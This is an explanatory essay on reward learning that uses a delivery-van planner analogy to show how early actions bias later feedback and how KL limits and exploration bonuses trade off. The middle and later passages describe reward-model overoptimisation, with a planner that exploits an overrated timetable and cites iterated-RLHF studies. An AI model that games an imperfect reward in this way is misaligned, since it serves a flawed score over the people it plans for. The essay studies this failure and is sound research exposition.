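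Every month a fifth of the remaining customers near the depot cancel. By December about 34 of those 500 are left, and the average weight among all remaining customers is 0.69. The night plan beats the day plan whenever the weight is below 0.75, so the planner keeps it, and the evidence now appears to support that choice. If the company had surveyed its customers before the first night run, the learner would have found a weight of 2 and the planner would have chosen the day plan.

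No resident changed their mind, and the planner wasn't trying to influence the survey. More answers from the remaining customers would only make the learner more confident in 0.69, and restarting it would give 0.69 again. To correct the estimate, the company would have to ask the people who left. An overcautious initial estimate can also be self-confirming. In a town where the true weight is 0.5, a planner that begins with a weight of 2 and learns only about plans it has run will stay with the day plan, worth 5, and never discover that the night plan is worth 6.

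Experimental support for this second combination is only partial. McKinney and colleagues showed that the first policy's behaviour shapes the comparisons and, through them, the reward function, but they varied how long that policy trained, not how soon it acted. Wang and colleagues describe policies and reward models that adapt to each other during training and develop shared blind spots. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward learning and policy training, and found that some runs overoptimised so badly that changing the policy's starting point couldn't rescue them. This would be expected if early rounds had spoiled the later evidence, but a reward model that was poor for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

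### Remedies that work against each other

Even when a developer knows the cause of a failure, the remedy may make another failure worse. A tight KL limit keeps the planner near timetables that people have judged, but it can also hold the planner at a local optimum. In the three-van example, staying at the old depot scores 10 and moving the whole fleet scores 14. If the planner learned from records in which each van independently used the new depot on 5 per cent of days, then moving all three every day has a KL divergence of 9 nats from that starting point. Under any limit below about 5.6 nats, the best permitted policy is to keep all three vans at the old depot.

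If the company relaxes the limit to 5.6 nats, it also allows much worse plans. Suppose the same records include a very noisy timetable on one day in a thousand. If Û overrated that timetable, the planner could run it on about 87 per cent of days. The limit restricts how far the planner moves from past behaviour, and here the useful change is further away than the harmful one.

Exploration bonuses and pessimism conflict more directly, since bonuses add points for unfamiliar plans and pessimism deducts them. If the company applies both to the same score, they may cancel out. It can instead use the bonus to choose which plans to simulate and show to residents, and the deduction to choose which plans to run.

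Training the policy thoroughly between rounds of questions has a similar drawback. McKinney and colleagues found that it produced better samplers but worse reward functions. A company that wants a good planner and a good reward function would have to keep asking about mediocre timetables after its planner had stopped proposing them.

Waiting for more answers prevents harm from early action, but some answers come only from experience. Residents may not know how they would sleep through four night runs until they have tried. They could find out in a short trial on a few streets, which the company could end quickly. The company would also need to ask everyone who cancelled during the trial, because their answers are the ones the trial tends to lose.
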